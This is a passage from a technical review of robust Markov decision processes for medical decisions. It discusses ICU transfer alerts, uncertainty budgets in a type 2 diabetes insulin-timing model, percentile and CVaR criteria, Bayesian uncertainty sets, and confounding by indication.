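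The total number of deaths gives a further check. Hu and colleagues report a mortality of 3.2% in the 174,632 hospitalizations, or about 5,600 deaths. If we treat hospitalizations as independent, the 95% interval for this rate is 3.12% to 3.28%, a relative error of less than 3% in either direction. The simulated hospital has a different mix of patients, so its mortality is not directly comparable. But for a policy close to the hospitals' existing practice, sampling error cannot plausibly hide an increase of 40% to 50%.

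The rectangular set permits such tables because it limits each coefficient separately but not the total. An analyst could exclude them by requiring every table to reproduce the mortality observed under the hospitals' past practice, which is one of the links between rows that Iskandar lists. The worst case would then be harder to compute but much more believable.

Past mortality is a weaker guide to policies that transfer far more patients than the hospitals did, whose results depend more on the effect of early transfer. The single-patient model assumes that 47.6% of patients die after a crash but only 0.09% after an early transfer. The hospital simulation uses separate figures for each score, from 0.01% at score 1 to 6.84% at score 10. None of the three uncertainty sets allows for errors in these figures. Grand-Clément describes the two single-patient figures as averages from the data, so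 they may partly reflect differences between the patients. Hu and colleagues used an instrumental variable to avoid this problem. If the true benefit of early transfer is smaller than assumed, the model's optimal policy transfers too many patients, and a robust policy that treats the benefit as exact transfers even more.

### Results of the alert system in practice

Kaiser Permanente uses the score to alert clinicians, who then decide what to do. According to *Timely Alerts Reduce Mortality*, the system scans patients' records every hour and issues an alert when the score passes a threshold. Specially trained nurses who cover the whole region review the record. If the patient may need help, they contact the unit's rapid response team, which assesses the patient and decides on further steps with the physician. A transfer to intensive care is only one possible result. *Advance Alert Monitor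 Program* (2023), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that clinicians may also use the warning to match the care plan to the patient's goals.

Hospitals had long relied on scores that staff calculate by hand, which Hu and colleagues describe as coarse and prone to both false alarms and missed cases. The automated early warning score in their study, EDIP2, produced less than half as many false alarms as one widely used manual score when both identified the same share of transfers. Better prediction does not guarantee better outcomes, however, and Escobar (2020) pointed out in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* that few studies had reported what happened to patients after automated alerts.

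Kaiser Permanente introduced the system at different hospitals at different times between August 2016 and February 2019. This allowed Escobar's evaluation to compare 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the system to patients who reached it at hospitals that did not have the system yet. Healthcare Innovation's *Kaiser Predictive Analytics Tool Reduces Hospital Mortality, Study Finds* (2020) reports that mortality was 16% lower in the group with the alert system.

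This is encouraging evidence that an early response helps. It is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial, because other improvements in care during those years could have contributed to the benefit. It also reflects the combined effect of the alert, the nurses' review and the response team, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from earlier transfers.

The result raises doubts about the size of the benefit in the single-patient model. If early transfer reduced the risk of death from 47.6% to 0.09% for patients who would otherwise crash, a system that identified many of them in time might be expected to save more than 16% of those who would have died. The comparison is rough, because many patients with an alert would never have crashed and many did not go to intensive care. To find the best threshold, hospitals would need to vary the score at which they offer a bed, ideally at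 random, and compare mortality and occupancy.

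## Uncertainty budgets and a study of type 2 diabetes treatment

Separate intervals limit each error but not the combination of errors, which is why the rectangular set in the Kaiser study produced such extreme tables. The same problem arises within a single row, because the sorting procedure leaves at most one probability away from its limits. In a row with ten outcomes, at least nine probabilities are therefore at whichever limit is worse for the patient, a combination that sampling error rarely produces.

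Zhang and colleagues keep the intervals but cap the total deviation in each row. They call this cap an uncertainty budget and take the idea from Bertsimas and Sim's work on optimization with uncertain coefficients.

### Deviations as shares of an interval

Let δ⁻(s′) and δ⁺(s′) be the distances from the estimate p̂(s′) to the lower and upper limits of its interval. The share z(s′) is the part of that distance that a candidate probability p(s′) uses:

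z(s′) = (p̂(s′) − p(s′)) / δ⁻(s′) if p(s′) is below the estimate,

z(s′) = (p(s′) − p̂(s′)) / δ⁺(s′) if it is above.

A probability at its estimate has a share of 0, and one at a limit has a share of 1. The budget Γ (gamma) requires the shares in a row to satisfy

Σ z(s′) ≤ Γ.

The uncertainty set contains only the nominal model when Γ = 0, and it consists of the plain intervals when Γ equals the number of health states, because the cap then has no effect.

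The table applies several budgets to the High row of the ward, using the normal-approximation intervals. The last column gives the approximate chance that the resulting set contains the true row.

| Γ | Low | High | Emergency | Worst-case value of waiting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.871 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.600 | 0.131 | 0.832 | 55% |
| 1.5 | 0.254 | 0.600 | 0.146 | 0.813 | 83% |
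| 2 | 0.235 | 0.614 | 0.151 | 0.800 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.627 | 0.151 | 0.793 | 96% |

Because the row must sum to 1, no probability can deviate alone. With Γ = 1, the worst case shifts 0.031 of probability from Low to emergency, which moves Low 0.40 of the distance to its limit and emergency 0.60 of the distance to its own. An early operation is worth 0.85, so the robust choice switches from waiting to operating at a budget of about 0.55.

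The cap stops affecting the result before Γ reaches the number of states. In the ward, the worst row under plain intervals has shares of 1, 1 and 0.32, so any budget above 2.32 gives the same result. Zhang's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Robust Optimal Control for Medical Treatment Decisions*, calls this point the effective budget. If the health states always rank in the same order and no two have the same value, the effective budget lies between K − 1 and K, where K is the largest number of outcomes with nonzero estimates in any row.

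### One linear program per row

To find the worst row under a budget, the analyst solves a small optimization problem. Given the current values v(s′) of the next states, the problem is to minimize Σ p(s′) v(s′) subject to

p(s′) = p̂(s′) − δ⁻(s′) z⁻(s′) + δ⁺(s′) z⁺(s′) for every s′,

Σ p(s′) = 1,

Σ ( z⁻(s′) + z⁺(s′) ) ≤ Γ,

with every p, z⁻ and z⁺ between 0 and 1. Here z⁻ and z⁺ are the downward and upward shares. A probability cannot be above and below its estimate at once, so one of its two shares should be zero. Written as a constraint, z⁻(s′) × z⁺(s′) = 0, this would make the problem nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues prove that the analyst can leave it out. If both shares are positive, canceling the overlap leaves p(s′) unchanged and lowers the total share, so the constraint never changes the minimum.

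This leaves a linear program with 30 variables for a row of ten outcomes. The budget applies to each row separately, so the rows stay independent and robust value iteration works as before, with this program replacing the sorting procedure. In Zhang's experiments, solving the full diabetes model took about 20 minutes with the linear version, about three hours with the nonlinear version, and one second as an ordinary MDP.

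### The diabetes model

The study is about when patients with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes should start each of three drugs: metformin and sulfonylurea, which are pills, and insulin. The health state is the patient's HbA1c, a blood test result that reflects average blood glucose, divided into ten ranges from below 6% to 10% and above. Every three months, from diagnosis (at about age 53 for men and 55 for women) until age 100, the policy determines which drugs to add.

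In the model, metformin and sulfonylurea lower HbA1c by a fixed percentage, and insulin keeps it under control from then on. Each quarter is worth 0.25 QALYs, minus deductions for side effects and symptoms of high blood glucose. The process ends at the first major complication (such as a heart attack, stroke, kidney failure or amputation), severe hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood glucose), or death. Only the transition probabilities between HbA1c ranges are uncertain, since the model treats the risks of complications as exact.

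The transition probabilities come from the records of a large US health plan. Zhang and colleagues report 337 men and 272 women, each with 15 HbA1c results within five years. The 337 is probably a misprint for 377, the figure in Zhang's thesis. The printed probabilities support this, because they are simple fractions, such as 30/45 and 11/45, and the denominators of the ten rows add up to 377 for men and 272 for women. These totals also suggest that each patient contributed only one transition. The row for women with an HbA1c of 9% to 9.5% appears to be based on four observations.

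Zhang and colleagues computed 99% Sison–Glaz intervals for each row. If the rows are independent and each row's intervals have their stated coverage, the chance that the intervals for all ten rows contain the true values is about 90%.

### The measured price of robustness

The nominal policy yields 62.53 QALYs for men and 65.74 for women. If the probabilities can lie anywhere in the plain intervals, its worst cases are 61.70 and 64.47, which are 0.82 and 1.27 QALYs lower. The policy that is robust to the full intervals yields 62.44 and 65.63 under the nominal probabilities, so full protection lowers QALYs under those probabilities by 0.09 for men and 0.11 for women, or between four and six weeks of healthy life.

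These totals count from birth. The 62.53 QALYs for men include about 53 years before diagnosis, which no treatment policy can change, and about 9.5 QALYs after it. The worst-case deterioration is about 9% of the QALYs after diagnosis for men and 12% for women, compared with 1% and 2% of the totals. Full protection reduces QALYs after diagnosis by about 1%. In the liver transplant study, the robust policy at 95% confidence lost almost 10% of life expectancy on average.

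The model also stops counting QALYs at the first complication. A patient who has a mild stroke at 70 and lives to 85 accrues none for the last 15 years. The differences therefore measure quality-adjusted time free of major complications and don't translate directly into lifetime QALYs.

In Zhang's thesis, a robust policy improves the worst case by 0.19 QALYs for men and 0.40 for women. These are the relevant figures to compare with aspirin for preventing heart attacks, which gains about 0.04 QALYs per patient. Zhang and colleagues instead compare aspirin's gain with the deterioration of the nominal policy, which is more than ten times as large, but no policy could avoid most of that deterioration.

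The thesis also shows how the trade-off changes with Γ. Its figures differ slightly from those above because it describes an earlier version of the study that used a different type of interval. Each row of the table shows results for the policy that is optimal under the given budget. The worst case is always over the full intervals, and the average is over 10,000 randomly sampled tables.

| Γ used to choose the policy | Men, worst case | Men, average | Women, worst case | Women, average |
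|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.73 | 62.52 | 64.51 | 65.71 |
| 1 | 61.77 | 62.52 | 64.67 | 65.71 |
| 2 | 61.82 | 62.51 | 64.86 | 65.68 |
| 3 | 61.87 | 62.50 | 64.91 | 65.64 |
| 4 | 61.91 | 62.47 | 64.91 | 65.62 |
| 5 | 61.92 | 62.44 | 64.91 | 65.59 |
| 10 | 61.92 | 62.43 | 64.91 | 65.59 |

A small uncertainty budget achieves much of the possible improvement in the worst case with a much smaller share of the loss in average performance. For women, a budget of 2 achieves almost nine tenths of the improvement with less than a third of the loss. For men, it achieves about half of the improvement with an eighth of the loss. The later version has the same pattern. For women, a budget of 2 raises the worst case from 64.47 to 64.87 and lowers nominal performance only from 65.74 to 65.70.

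The confidence level matters much less than the budget. Zhang and colleagues tried levels of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% and found only moderate differences. The small samples are one likely reason. In the women's table, 36 of the 54 nonzero probabilities already have a lower limit of zero at 99% confidence, so a higher level could not reduce those limits.

They also drew 1,000 tables at random for each sex and used each table unchanged for the patient's whole life. The nominal policy had the highest average QALYs and the largest standard deviation, and the policies with the most protection had the lowest of both. The standard deviations differed little, with all of them between 0.05 and 0.06 QALYs for men and between about 0.09 and 0.10 for women. Even the worst sampled table gave much better results than the theoretical worst case, for reasons the next section explains.

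The theoretical worst case lets the table change every quarter, which could make it too pessimistic. In the thesis, this makes little difference. Zhang computed an upper bound on the best achievable worst-case value with a single fixed table, and it exceeds the value with changing tables by less than 0.01 QALYs for every budget. The corresponding bounds in the later version, 62.30 for men and 65.69 for women, are too loose to show whether the difference is also small there.

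### A deliberately small sample

Zhang deliberately used a small sample to make the effect of the budget visible, so the deterioration of 0.82 and 1.27 QALYs does not reflect the actual uncertainty in the health plan's data. The thesis estimates the same transitions from 37,501 patients, who supplied 30,249 pairs of tests about three months apart. That is about 47 times as many observations as in the small sample, so the intervals would be about seven times narrower, and both the deterioration and the benefit of a robust policy would probably be much smaller.

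In another respect, the uncertainty sets are too small, because they hold unseen transitions at zero. This rules out 46 of the 100 possible transitions in the women's table, yet 37 of those 46 occur in the larger data set. For example, none of the four women with an HbA1c of 9% to 9.5% moved to 10% or above, but 12.5% of such women in the larger data set did. The table estimated from the larger data set therefore lies outside the uncertainty set for any budget.

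### Why the robust policy starts insulin earlier

The nominal policy relies heavily on metformin, while the policy for the full intervals moves patients to insulin much sooner. Zhang and colleagues note that endocrinologists debate both strategies.

As in the model of transfers to intensive care, only the value of waiting is uncertain. Unfavorable transition probabilities make HbA1c rise faster in patients on pills, but the model assumes that insulin controls HbA1c regardless. Allowing for errors in the estimates of insulin's effect or its risk of hypoglycemia could shrink or reverse the shift.

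In this study, the benefit of robustness depends more on how the model represents hypoglycemia than on Γ. In one version of the thesis model, a hypoglycemic episode ends the process, as a stroke does, and insulin carries a 0.96% risk of an episode per quarter, including episodes that patients can manage without help. In the other version, hypoglycemia is a passing symptom that slightly lowers quality of life. The nominal policy then already treats aggressively, and the robust policy improves the worst case by only 0.008 QALYs for men and 0.004 for women, compared with 0.19 and 0.40 when an episode ends the process.

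### Budgets on the number of states

A budget within each row still lets all ten rows take their worst permitted values at once. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* prevents this by capping the number of deviating states, D.

Unlike Γ, D can have a probabilistic justification. If the states deviate independently and the expected number of deviations is A, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is at most

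A + (1/3) ln(1/δ) × ( 1 + √( 1 + 18A / ln(1/δ) ) ).

With ten states that each deviate with probability 10%, the bound at 95% confidence is 4.6, so protecting against four deviating states is enough. With 100 such states, protecting against 18 is enough.

However, capping the number of deviations assumes that most states have exactly their estimated probabilities. That is reasonable for occasional shocks, such as a storm on a helicopter route, but not for sampling error, which affects every estimated row of the transition matrix. With sampling error, the expected number of deviations is practically the number of states, so the cap does not make the worst case less pessimistic.

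A cap across states also links the rows, which makes the problem harder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study policies that assign one fixed action to each state in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*. They prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard even when there are only two periods and only one final reward can deviate. For this case they give a fast algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best possible value. When transition probabilities can deviate in two state-action pairs, even deciding whether any such policy has a worst-case value above zero is NP-hard.

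Choosing actions at random can also improve the worst case, as with the two drugs for an infection. In an example from Wu and colleagues, choosing by coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, while every policy with fixed actions has a worst case of zero.

The problem becomes easy if nature can decide in each period whether to deviate and the staff see afterwards whether it did. The number of deviations left, d, then becomes part of the state. In each period, nature either uses the nominal row and keeps d, or uses the worst row and leaves d − 1. In the ward, waiting is worth 0.843 if nature can deviate in one period of a patient's stay, 0.825 if it can deviate in two, and 0.793 without a limit. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) extends this method to other sets that require tracking only a few possibilities. The review *Sequential Decision-Making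 under Uncertainty* (2024) treats the cap on deviating states as a special case of these sets.

But the assumptions are wrong for a misestimated probability, because the error is present in every period and staff cannot tell from one patient's outcome that the estimate was off. The budget within rows is therefore better suited to clinical records than the other kind.

### How to set Γ

Zhang argues that Γ is easier to interpret than a count of deviating states because it measures how far the probabilities can be from their estimates. But Γ has no direct statistical meaning, and the same value can restrict some rows much more than others. Women with an HbA1c below 6% have only two possible next states in the sample, so a budget of 2 does not restrict their row. In a row with seven outcomes, the same budget excludes most of the extreme combinations. The definition allows a different Γ for each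 row, so an analyst could set each one as a fraction of that row's effective budget.

An analyst could also choose Γ based on coverage. Any budget that excludes part of the interval set lowers the coverage, but not always by much. In the ward, a budget of 2 still gives 94% coverage and raises the worst case from 0.793 to 0.800. An analyst who needs 95% could start from slightly wider intervals and use simulation to find the budget that gives that coverage.

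A lower bound for a single policy can hold even when the uncertainty set misses the true row. With Γ = 1, the set for the High row contains the true row only about 55% of the time, but its lower bound for waiting would hold in about 94% of samples, because most of the rows outside the set are no worse for waiting than the worst row inside it. As with other small sets, this applies only to a policy the analyst fixed in advance.

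The most practical solution is to use Γ only to generate candidate policies, and then to evaluate them all over the same full intervals. A policy's worst case within its own budget can look much better than its worst case over the full intervals. For men, the policy for a budget of 2 has a worst case of 62.19 QALYs within that budget but 61.82 over the full intervals. If the full intervals have simultaneous coverage, the second figure is a valid lower bound however the analyst chose Γ. Using the same intervals for every candidate also lets clinicians compare them directly. For the women in the thesis, the policy for a budget of 2 is 0.05 QALYs worse than the fully protected policy in the worst case, but 0.09 QALYs better on average.

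## Why random sampling and worst-case analysis give different answers

Researchers in medicine usually check a decision model with a probabilistic sensitivity analysis. They give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, then run the model hundreds or thousands of times, drawing a new random value for every parameter each time. They report the spread of the results and often the share of runs in which each option was best.

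A Dirichlet distribution, which is defined over sets of probabilities that sum to 1, is the natural choice for a row of transition probabilities. If the analyst considers every possible row equally plausible before seeing the records, the Dirichlet parameters are the recorded counts plus one. For the High row of the ward, they are 61 for Low, 121 for High and 21 for an emergency.

Over many draws from this distribution, waiting in High is worth 0.868 on average, and 90% of the draws give a value between 0.826 and 0.907. Waiting is better than operating early, which is worth 0.85, in about 78% of the draws. About two draws in a thousand fall below 0.793, the worst case over the normal-approximation intervals. Random sampling therefore reaches the worst case in the ward, although it stayed far from it in the intensive care and diabetes models.

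### Why random draws rarely approach the worst case

The ward is unusual because its value depends on a single uncertain quantity, the share of emergencies among the exits from High. Suppose instead that a policy's value depends on 100 independent errors of equal effect, each uniformly distributed between −e and e. In the worst case, every error is at its unfavorable limit and the total loss is 100e. Each error has a standard deviation of e/√3, or about 0.58e, so the standard deviation of the total is √100 × 0.58e, or about 5.8e. The worst case is therefore more than 17 standard deviations from the average. Even a loss of 50e, half the worst case, has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁷.

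The worst case grows in proportion to the number of errors, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, because independent errors mostly cancel.

| Independent errors | Worst total | Standard deviation | Typical worst of 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e | 0.58e | 1.0e |
| 10 | 10e | 1.8e | 6.5e |
| 100 | 100e | 5.8e | 22e |

With 100 errors and only 20 draws, the worst total is typically about 11e. Grand-Clément and colleagues drew 20 tables with 130 coefficients each, and, as expected, these random tables changed mortality far less than the worst tables did.

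The diabetes results fit this arithmetic fairly well. In the thesis, Zhang drew 10,000 tables with a random walk that covers the permitted rows roughly evenly, treating each row separately. Under the nominal policy, men had 62.52 QALYs on average and 62.30 in the lowest draw, while the theoretical worst case was 61.73. The lowest draw was therefore 28% of the way from the average to the worst case for men, and 29% for women. In the version of the model that treats hypoglycemia as a passing symptom, it was 51% and 65% of the way. The lowest draw probably came closer to the worst case there because the policy in that version moves patients to insulin early, after which the uncertain transitions no longer matter, so fewer errors affect the result.

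The fully robust policy protects against tables that none of these draws resembled. For men, its lowest sampled result was 62.21 QALYs, slightly worse than the nominal policy's 62.30, although its theoretical worst case is better. Among the robust policies, only the one with an uncertainty budget of 1 had a higher lowest sampled result than the nominal policy, by about 0.001 QALYs for men and 0.012 for women.

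### Two readings of the gap

Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that randomly perturbing the parameters "may be misleading" because it leaves out combinations that do great harm even though each parameter moves only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap but suggest that protecting against the theoretical worst case "may be overly conservative for some decision makers".

Independent errors produce this gap in any large model, so the gap alone can't settle this. It matters more whether the errors are independent. If every pair of the 100 errors has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 5.8e to 19e. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 41e, and a loss of 50e is no longer unusual. An analyst who samples the errors independently will not see this larger spread, however many samples they draw.

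Zhang and colleagues have the better argument about sampling error in separately counted rows. If patients follow the Markov model, the errors in different rows are nearly independent, so it is extremely unlikely that all of them harm the patient. The shared physiological causes that Grand-Clément and colleagues point to can make the true probabilities in two rows similar without making their sampling errors similar. The errors become linked if the same patients, with the same unrecorded traits, supply many of the observations in several rows.

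When one estimate, such as a relative risk, enters several rows of the transition matrix, its error shifts them all together. Drawing a separate relative risk for each row would make the results look much too stable. The analyst should draw it once per run and use that value in every row that depends on it.

Sampling has two other weaknesses, both unrelated to correlation. Draws centered on the point estimates inherit the optimizer's curse, and they cannot include transitions that are absent from the data and that the analyst has assigned zero probability. The worst case over the intervals also excludes these transitions.

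### Are all values inside the intervals equally likely?

The likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed records under given parameters, is highest at the estimate and falls toward the limits of the confidence interval. At the limit of a 95% interval, it is only about a seventh of its maximum. Grand-Clément and colleagues defend their worst-case values as "as likely as the nominal parameters" because they lie inside the confidence intervals, but lying inside an interval does not make values equally likely.

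Several rows all being at their worst is much less likely than one row being at its worst. The worst row for the ward has a log-likelihood 4.5 below the maximum, so the records are about 90 times less probable under that row than under the estimates. In a model with ten such rows, each at its own worst, the log-likelihood is 45 below the maximum, and the records are more than 10¹⁹ times less probable than under the estimates.

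The maximum log-likelihood is a misleading standard of comparison, because the true table almost never matches the estimates exactly. Ten rows with three outcomes each have 20 free probabilities, so the log-likelihood of the true table is typically about 10 below the maximum. A 95% likelihood region for the whole table includes tables up to 15.7 below the maximum. A drop of 45 is far larger than sampling error produces, even though every probability is within its interval.

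The worst case is still a valid lower bound, but in a large model with independent errors, the chance that the true value lies below it is usually much smaller than the 5% implied by the confidence level.

### Percentiles and conditional value at risk

An analyst who is willing to specify a distribution can ask for a bound with the intended probability. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study policies chosen by a percentile of their value. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the records, and updates it with the records to obtain a posterior. The percentile criterion then looks for the policy with the largest y for which

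Pr( R(π, P) ≥ y | records ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 5%, y is the 5th percentile of the policy's value over the posterior, also called its value at risk. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, presents the criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views. A smaller α makes the criterion more pessimistic.

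A percentile doesn't depend on how bad the results below it are. Two treatments can have the same 5th percentile of 0.80 even if one never falls much below that and the other falls to 0.50. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of the posterior, so it differs between the two treatments.

For the ward, the distribution from the sensitivity analysis above is the posterior for a uniform prior.

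| Criterion | Value of waiting | Better choice in High |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.868 | Wait |
| 5th percentile | 0.826 | Operate |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.815 | Operate |
| Worst case over the intervals | 0.793 | Operate |

The hospital would operate under any percentile below the 22nd, so in this example moderate caution and extreme caution lead to the same decision. But the reported bound is quite different, since the 5th percentile is 0.033 higher than the worst case over the intervals.

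*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) gives a practical reason for reporting a policy's high-confidence value before using the policy. If the value is too low, the people responsible can still collect more data or choose another strategy.

### Why a percentile is hard to optimize

Calculating these criteria for one policy is easy. The analyst draws 10,000 tables from the posterior, evaluates the policy under each, and sorts the results. The 500th lowest result estimates the 5th percentile, and the average of the lowest 500 estimates the CVaR. Finding the policy that does best on these criteria is much harder, and for the percentile it is NP-hard.

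A fixed but unknown table is difficult to handle because it links all periods. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that the usual recursion fails even for the plain average. A process earns 1 in each period until it ends. After each period it continues with probability X, which is fixed but unknown and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the value is 1/(1 − 0.5X), which averages 1.386. A recursion that replaces X by its average of 0.5 in every period gives 1.333. This is too low because the recursion does not account for the fact that a process that has already continued for several periods probably has a high X.

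Benyamine and colleagues then prove a much more general result about criteria that depend only on the distribution of a policy's value and never get worse when the value rises in every possible table. If the unknown table stays fixed and the rows are independent, only the worst case and the best case, of these criteria, satisfy a state-by-state recursion in every model. If nature draws a new table each period, the average does too. Percentiles and CVaR do not in either setting. This helps explain why robust MDPs remain the standard method even though few clinicians would choose a pure worst case as their goal.

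The result does not rule out other algorithms. Benyamine and colleagues suggest adding information to the state or improving a policy with gradient methods. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a coherent risk measure (a class that includes CVaR) to the posterior for objectives other than an expected total.

For many clinical questions, the analyst can avoid this problem. The intensive care study, for example, compared only 11 threshold policies. An analyst could evaluate all 11 on the same 10,000 posterior draws and choose the one with the best percentile or CVaR. This would require 110,000 evaluations of a ten-state model, which is little work for a computer.

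### Sets fitted to the value function

When there are too many policies to list, a robust MDP can give an approximate answer. If a set contains 95% of the posterior, a policy's worst case over the set can't exceed its 5th percentile. This bound is safe but may be far below the percentile, so the set should be no larger than necessary. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) states the general principle of looking for the least conservative set that still controls the chance of disappointment.

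Petrik and Russell compare two Bayesian sets. The first is a credible region, the smallest L1 ball around the posterior average that contains the true row with the required probability. With S states and A actions, they set that probability to 1 − δ/(SA) for each row, a Bonferroni correction for a total error of δ.

The second set only has to meet the weaker condition described earlier, which is that its worst row gives an average no higher than the true row does. That average depends on the values of the next states, which in turn depend on the set, so Petrik and Russell compute the set and the values together:

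1. Start with a guess for the values of the states.
2. For each state and action, use posterior draws to find the level that the average value of the next state exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains a row at or below this level, for every list of values collected so far.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets.
5. Stop if the sets are also safe for the new values. Otherwise add the new values to the list and return to step 2.

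The procedure may never stop by itself, so the analyst can end it after a fixed number of rounds and use the credible region for any row that still fails the test.

Petrik and Russell also tested an informative prior, using an inventory problem with normally distributed demand. In that test, credible regions gave much tighter bounds than Hoeffding sets, and fitted sets gave even tighter ones. In both this test and the earlier one with a single transition, they drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the method used, so the tests do not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

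They then tested complete MDPs. The first was RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which an agent decides whether to swim against a current. With an uninformative prior, credible regions were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets there, while fitted sets were clearly better. The second modeled a growing animal population with 20 population levels, in which a manager decides each period whether to apply a control treatment. Fitted sets again gave the tightest bounds. But none of the robust bounds failed in either problem, although the confidence levels allowed failures in 5% and 10% of cases. Petrik and Russell conclude that even the fitted sets are too conservative. The likely reason is that the robust MDP allows every row to reach its unfavorable limit at once, which also explains the table of independent errors.

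Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the sets entirely. Their recursion takes a percentile in each state:

V(s) = max over a of the α-percentile of Σ p(s′) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ), with p drawn from the posterior.

This is consistent with the result of Benyamine and colleagues, because the recursion computes a lower bound on the percentile of the total value rather than the percentile itself. In the ward, only one row is uncertain, so the bound equals the percentile and the recursion gives exactly 0.826. With more uncertain rows, the analyst has to divide the permitted error among them, which makes the bound looser.

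Lobo and colleagues show how conservative credible regions can be, using one transition to three possible states worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1. At 80% confidence, the worst case over the credible region is 0.025, while they report a 20th percentile of 0.17 (an exact calculation gives 0.15). The value falls below 0.025 only if the bad outcome has a probability above 0.18, which has a posterior chance of about 2%, so the 80% region gives about 98% protection. They also show that credible regions can grow considerably with the number of states, whereas the sets implied by their recursion do not. In experiments on three problems, their method produced less conservative policies.

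### The price of a prior

A Bayesian bound holds with its stated probability only if the prior is reasonable, whereas a bound from confidence intervals with simultaneous coverage does so whatever the true table is. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it matters most in the rare and severe states that worry clinicians.

Suppose the ward had recorded no emergencies in 200 patient-periods. With the uniform prior, the 95% upper limit for the risk of an emergency is 1.5% per period. If the analyst adds half an observation to each count instead of a whole one, the limit falls to just under 1%. Both priors are common, and the records give no reason to prefer either.

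In the diabetes study, a uniform prior over the ten HbA1c ranges would add ten imaginary observations to a row that appears to be based on four real ones, so the prior would have more than twice the weight of the data. But it would give unseen transitions a positive probability. A better prior could come from the health plan's larger data set or from neighboring rows, and clinicians could check it before the analyst computes any policy.

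Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, offer an alternative for analysts who can't settle on one distribution. They use nested sets, each with a confidence level, such as a 50% set inside a 95% set. These levels limit how much probability can lie far from the estimates without specifying the exact distribution. The policy maximizes the expected value under the least favorable distribution consistent with those levels. Extreme tables still affect the result, but only with the small probability the confidence levels allow.

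## Errors that confidence intervals leave out

A confidence interval accounts for the error from having a limited number of records, but not for flaws that all the records share. If the ward's records make waiting look safer than it is, the interval surrounds the wrong probability, and even the worst case within it can be too optimistic.

Suppose that in each period, half of the patients in High look unwell, and staff notice this but do not record it. If staff wait, 18% of the patients who look unwell have an emergency, compared with 8% of the others. Staff wait with 20% of the patients who look unwell and 80% of the others, and operate on the rest. The recorded emergency rate among patients who wait is then 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 8% = 10%, the same as in the earlier example. But if staff waited with everyone, the rate would be 13%.

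Suppose also that 60% of both groups stay in High, so that 27% of all patients would move to Low instead of the recorded 30%. Waiting is then worth 0.833, less than the 0.85 for operating early. The table shows the worst case over the normal-approximation intervals as the ward collects more records with the same flaw.

| Patient-periods of waiting | Interval for emergencies | Worst-case value of waiting |
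|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.049–0.151 | 0.793 |
| 2,000 | 0.084–0.116 | 0.848 |
| 20,000 | 0.095–0.105 | 0.864 |

With 200 patient-periods, the interval still contains 13%, and the robust policy correctly chooses to operate. With 2,000, the worst case is higher than the true value of 0.833, so it is no longer a valid bound. With 20,000, the worst case exceeds 0.85, and the extra records have led the robust policy to wait, which is the wrong choice.

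### Confounding by indication

Confounding by indication is a bias that arises when doctors choose treatments for reasons that affect the outcome but aren't in the records. It can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. For example, if surgeons refuse to operate on the frailest patients, waiting looks more dangerous in the records than it is.

One remedy for unmeasured confounding is an instrumental variable, such as intensive care unit occupancy in the study by Hu and colleagues. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* applied the method to 8,201 patients whom doctors had considered for intensive care, 82.3% of whom were admitted. The best instrument was the physician's main specialization. The instrumental models reduced the differences between the groups but found no significant effect of admission on hospital mortality. This is weak evidence against a benefit,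 because instrumental estimates use only part of the variation in treatment and are therefore imprecise. They would also be biased if some specialists provided better care on the ward.

Without a good instrument, an analyst can assume a limit on the confounding and compute the worst case within it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, limit how much an unrecorded factor can change the odds of receiving a treatment. Knowing the factor may multiply or divide those odds by at most Λ (lambda), so Λ = 1 means no confounding. Let π be the share of patients in a state who received the treatment. Each true transition probability is then between

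π + (1 − π)/Λ and π + (1 − π)Λ

times the recorded one. These limits form a separate set for each state and action, so robust value iteration works as before.

In the ward, staff wait with half of all patients in High, so the odds of waiting are 1. The odds are 4 for patients who look well and 1/4 for those who look unwell, so Λ is 4. The true probabilities can then be between 0.625 and 2.5 times the recorded ones, so the worst-case value of waiting is 0.709 even if the recorded probabilities contain no sampling error. This bound is valid but far below the true value of 0.833.

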